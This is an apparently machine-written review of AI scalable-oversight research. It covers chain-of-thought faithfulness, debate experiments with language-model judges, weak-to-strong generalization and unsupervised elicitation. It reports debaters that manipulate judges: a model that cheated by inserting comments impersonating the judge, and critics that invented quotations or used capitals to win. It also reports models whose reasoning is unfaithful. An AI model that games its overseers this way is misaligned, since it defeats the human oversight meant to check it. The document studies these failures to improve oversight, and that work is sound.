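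For the most capable models, the public evidence comes mostly from the developers. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They recommend a set of faithfulness tests, similar to the experiments above, that includes hints, damaged reasoning and paraphrasing. They found that none of the three companies reports the full set. Anthropic's internal audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that the model's reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios.

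OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete far more tasks than earlier models without any chain of thought. This weakens Perez's 2023 argument, which relied on models needing to write out their reasoning for the hardest tasks people give them. Astra presumably still needs to do this for some tasks, but fewer than before. It is also substantially better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but would probably need it to hide its reasoning deliberately.

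## Debate and scalable oversight: training experiments and a proposal

Debate adds an opponent to challenge a model's explanation of its own answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth a debater's best strategy.

At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan ran experiments towards a newer agenda that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for Anthropic and New York University. Some earlier versions of debate split the argument into a tree of claims and had the judge settle one disputed point. In the new version, the judge reads the whole exchange, and the debaters learn for themselves what kind of argument works. The experimenters train the judge on questions with known answers, while the debaters train against copies of themselves. The judge can leave a debate undecided if neither side makes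 a clear case. Bowman and Lanham accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve this way, and that others might be impossible to resolve.

### Arguing about a hidden passage

In a debate update from autumn 2023, Radhakrishnan's team examined whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for this kind of research. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and cut each question down to two answers. A debater model read the passage and wrote one argument for each answer. A judge model saw the question, the answers and both arguments, but not the passage.

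The debater wrote each argument without seeing the other, so it could rebut only the objections it expected. The team avoided back-and-forth debate because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

A program checked every quotation against the passage and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. This stops a debater from inventing evidence, but not from misusing it. In one published transcript, the passage was about how hard it would be for an American president to get away with an affair in 1996. The correct answer was a plan involving an aide and an adjoining hotel room. The opposing debater used verified quotes about how risky such plans are, then concluded that the foolproof method was to get the First Lady's permission.

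### The self-play reward

To check that selection could produce more convincing arguments, the team first sampled several arguments and kept the one that made the judge most confident. Debaters won more often as the number of samples grew. The team then trained the debater with reinforcement learning.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible outputs before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a logit of 2.0 and answer B a logit of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% for A. The argument for A then gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the argument for B gets −1.5. The same model wrote both arguments, so it learns to write more like the argument for A and less like the argument for B.

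This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the debater is rewarded for arguing for A even if B is right. The reward can depend on the truth only through the judge's decision, so in the final experiments the team also trained the judge to predict the correct answers. They used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for validation. All the models started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. For comparison, the team gave the same training to a "blind" judge that saw no arguments.

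| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge memorised training answers and did not improve on new questions. The other judge's lead grew from 5.9 points to 10.7, which suggests that this second judge learned something about evaluating arguments. With 500 questions, chance can easily shift a single figure by about two points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

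### Stronger debaters and stylistic tricks

Each figure in the table pools debaters of different strengths, so the improvement comes from training the judge. Training the debater made it more persuasive, and Radhakrishnan's blind reading of about 30 debates suggested that its arguments and evidence generally got better. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. This matters because debate is supposed to keep working as models improve. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was a more likely explanation than a flaw in debate.

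Accuracy also dropped sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other. The judge from step 50 did better in these debates than the earlier judges, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement.

In the early runs, when the debater argued for a wrong answer, it habitually began by writing that the correct choice might look right "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look supported the other one. Training the judge in parallel solved this, but Radhakrishnan warned that researchers would need to watch for debaters learning to exploit the judge in future. The solution also requires correct answers to train the judge with, which overseers will lack on the questions that matter most.

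As a next step, Radhakrishnan proposed addressing this problem through sandwiching, a kind of test that Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021. The overseer can't answer the test questions alone, but the experimenters know the correct answers. Radhakrishnan wanted to train a judge on many tasks, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task to see whether the judge still reached the right answers. Radhakrishnan considered the shortage of suitable tasks the biggest bottleneck.

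### Letting the judge abstain

A reader asked why the judge always had to choose an answer. Radhakrishnan called letting the judge abstain a reasonable addition that the team would probably make later. A dishonest debater could then no longer win just by looking slightly better than the opponent, because the judge would have to find the dishonest case sufficient and the honest one insufficient. Abstention would also make the honest debater's job harder, but Radhakrishnan found this acceptable, assuming that honesty has a built-in advantage. Radhakrishnan also doubted that abstention was essential, because the team mainly saw debate as suited to settings where average performance matters and a single bad verdict does little harm.

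The reader was contrasting the update with a study of debates between people. That study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), let judges stop whenever they liked and report how confident they were. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who stops at 50% scores −1, while one who stops at 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Judges who are unsure can therefore expect a better score if they report their uncertainty.

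The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team. They used hard QuALITY questions, and again only the debaters could read the passage. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which more skilful debaters should do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from the expert obscuring the evidence, and more skill would probably make that worse.

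Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't prompted it well enough.

### Persuasive models and truthful answers

A few months later, a collaboration that included Radhakrishnan got much better results from language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden passage and the verified quotes but ran three rounds, so debaters could respond to each other. They generated 16 candidate arguments at a time with GPT-4-Turbo and used the one that another model rated most persuasive, without training the debaters.

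| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the passage scored 92.5%, so debate closed well over half of the gap for the model judge. Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Letting the human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to accuracy.

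Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, a pattern missing from the 2023 update, because persuasion helped the correct side more than the incorrect one. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate results may differ from the update's because Khan's tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models, and they probably covered a wider range of skill.

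The results depend heavily on verified quotes. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The contributions statement lists Radhakrishnan among six people who advised on the research, while others ran the experiments.

### Without a hidden passage

In all these experiments, the judge was weaker only because it couldn't read some material, so a debater could help it just by quoting the right sentence. Future overseers, however, may have access to all the material and still not understand it.

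Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a harder baseline, a judge answering alone, when a passage was hidden from the judge, although giving the judge the passage worked better still. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

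Debate looked better when Kenton and colleagues let the models choose their side. A lone consultant was equally convincing to the judge whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. With an opponent, the judge identified wrong choices much more often and was only slightly less accurate on right ones. This is useful for training because a model learns to repeat the mistakes a judge approves.

More recent experiments help explain when an opponent is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither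 was true in the other two pairings. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This lends some support to Radhakrishnan's decision to start with opening statements, though in the 2023 experiments neither side saw the other's argument.

Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system got stronger.

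Human judges may benefit more reliably than models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific developments, with no hidden passage, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

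### Training against a frozen judge

The 2023 update trained debaters with reinforcement learning, but most later studies did not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) returned to training debaters, with a weaker judge that stayed frozen throughout. This is closer to the situation Radhakrishnan wanted to test, because the judge can't learn from correct answers during training.

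One model solved mathematics problems and tried to convince the judge that its solutions were right. When it trained without an opponent, it soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the two-point gain because developers who lack ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

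But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the team limited their length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and put its claims in capitals. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The manipulation Radhakrishnan noticed in 2023 was therefore an early case of a general problem. One remedy is to train the judge, which requires correct answers. Another is to limit the critic, which can prevent it from explaining a subtle error properly.

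### Better labels or better generalization

Debate tries to improve the judgements a model learns from. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed improving what a model learns from flawed judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they asked whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels could do better than those labels. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor, and the hope is that the strong model learns what the supervisor was trying to teach without copying the mistakes.

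Radhakrishnan's post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared the same month and argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction. Both are meant for cases where people struggle to evaluate what a model does. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization gets more out of weak supervision, and a developer can do both. The post also argued that even researchers who use only one should compare their results with the other.

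Radhakrishnan sketched two protocols that combine them:

- **Critiques and confidence.** A person compares two responses after the model has criticised both, then records a preference and a level of confidence. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts such preferences and scores outputs during later training. They either keep only the confident comparisons or use all of them and push the reward model towards confident predictions.
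- **Decomposition and noise.** A person splits a task into subtasks and gives them to copies of a weak model. A stronger model learns to imitate the whole arrangement, but the developers add noise to the labels. They hope that it will learn something more robust than how to simulate a person with a weak assistant.

The second protocol is related to factored decomposition, but a person does the decomposing. A November 2025 forum post, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, describes weak-to-strong generalization as Christiano's iterated amplification without the amplification step. By that description, Radhakrishnan's protocol restores the amplification step.

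Radhakrishnan offered these as examples and did not test them. Researchers had also kept the approaches apart for a practical reason. A weak model has to be able to follow instructions to take part in a debate, while generalization research benefits from a very large gap in capability between the models. In 2023 no pair of models met both conditions. The OpenAI team had used a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, which was far too weak to judge a debate. Small models have since become capable enough to act as judges, so this obstacle is less serious now.

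### One test for both

The most practical part of the proposal is a shared test. Researchers would choose a domain where they know the correct answers, hide them, and see which method performs best. A weaker language model can stand in for the human and may train on some of the correct answers, but no other model may. Debate, critiques and weak-to-strong training would then be scored on the same scale. For models that might deliberately undermine a method, Radhakrishnan called for separate adversarial tests and was unsure how weak-to-strong methods could pass them convincingly.

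Radhakrishnan also pointed out in the post that tasks people can check aren't necessarily easier than tasks they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for longer and are better at evaluating it. Developers could give an AI system strong supervision in a domain like cryptography, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a different domain of similar difficulty, instead of training it on easy tasks and hoping it behaves equally well on hard ones.

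This seems sensible when the domains are close. Radhakrishnan conceded that for a move as large as cryptography to population ethics, generalizing across domains is probably harder than generalizing to more difficult tasks, and he expected that developers would eventually need both kinds of generalization. Some evidence suggests that even smaller moves are difficult. Elasky and colleagues note that models still lag in areas such as creative writing and experimental design, where programs can't easily check the results. That concerns ability more than honesty, so it doesn't refute the proposal. But Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training extend beyond tasks with checkable answers, and so far nobody has shown that they do.

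### Objections to the distinction

In January 2025, a critic on the Alignment Forum argued that the post's categories are flawed. Many researchers use "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of supervising systems that people can't reliably grade. By that definition, weak-to-strong generalization is either part of scalable oversight or just an experimental model of the problem. The critic also asked what a weak-to-strong technique is, since the term sometimes means little more than the hope that a powerful model will generalize well.

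The objection to the definitions barely affects Radhakrishnan's main conclusion, because if both approaches belong to the same problem, there is even more reason to test them together. The question about techniques is more serious. Radhakrishnan's protocols do include specific steps, such as rewarding confidence or adding noise, but without experiments it's impossible to say whether those steps help or whether any benefit would come entirely from the critiques and decomposition.

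Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, largely agreed with Radhakrishnan about combining the approaches. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he wrote that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but that in practice developers would probably use both. One of his suggestions was to collect human verdicts on debates and train the most powerful model to extend those verdicts to new debates. Developers would then train the debaters on the model's verdicts instead of directly on the human ones.

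Leike, however, was more wary of generalization. He disliked the "leap of faith" required to use it on tasks that nobody can check. He preferred to use weak-to-strong methods to check models trained in other ways, or to reduce the human supervision needed. He also noted that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained this way would withstand a system optimising against it. In the 2026 debate experiments, an unopposed model quickly learned to fool a frozen judge, which suggests that this is worth worrying about.

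### Methods without human labels

In response to a method that uses no supervisor, Radhakrishnan commented that unsupervised alignment schemes deserved more attention. The method searches a model's activations for a pattern that behaves like truth, giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. What people believe has much the same logical structure as what is true, so the search could find the model's representation of human opinion instead of its representation of what is true.

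The method's author suggested telling the two apart with questions that only a superhuman model could answer, for which the human view should be "I don't know". Radhakrishnan objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant facts. The author replied that researchers could pick questions on which people have no opinion, and Radhakrishnan conceded this might work.

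A later review on the forum found that this particular method often picks up prominent features other than truth, and that much of its success came from how the researchers constructed the pairs of statements. There is better evidence for the broader point. In 2025 Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that an algorithm using no human labels was competitive with training on human labels for mathematics, common misconceptions and judgements of helpfulness. They also used it to train a chat assistant that outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.
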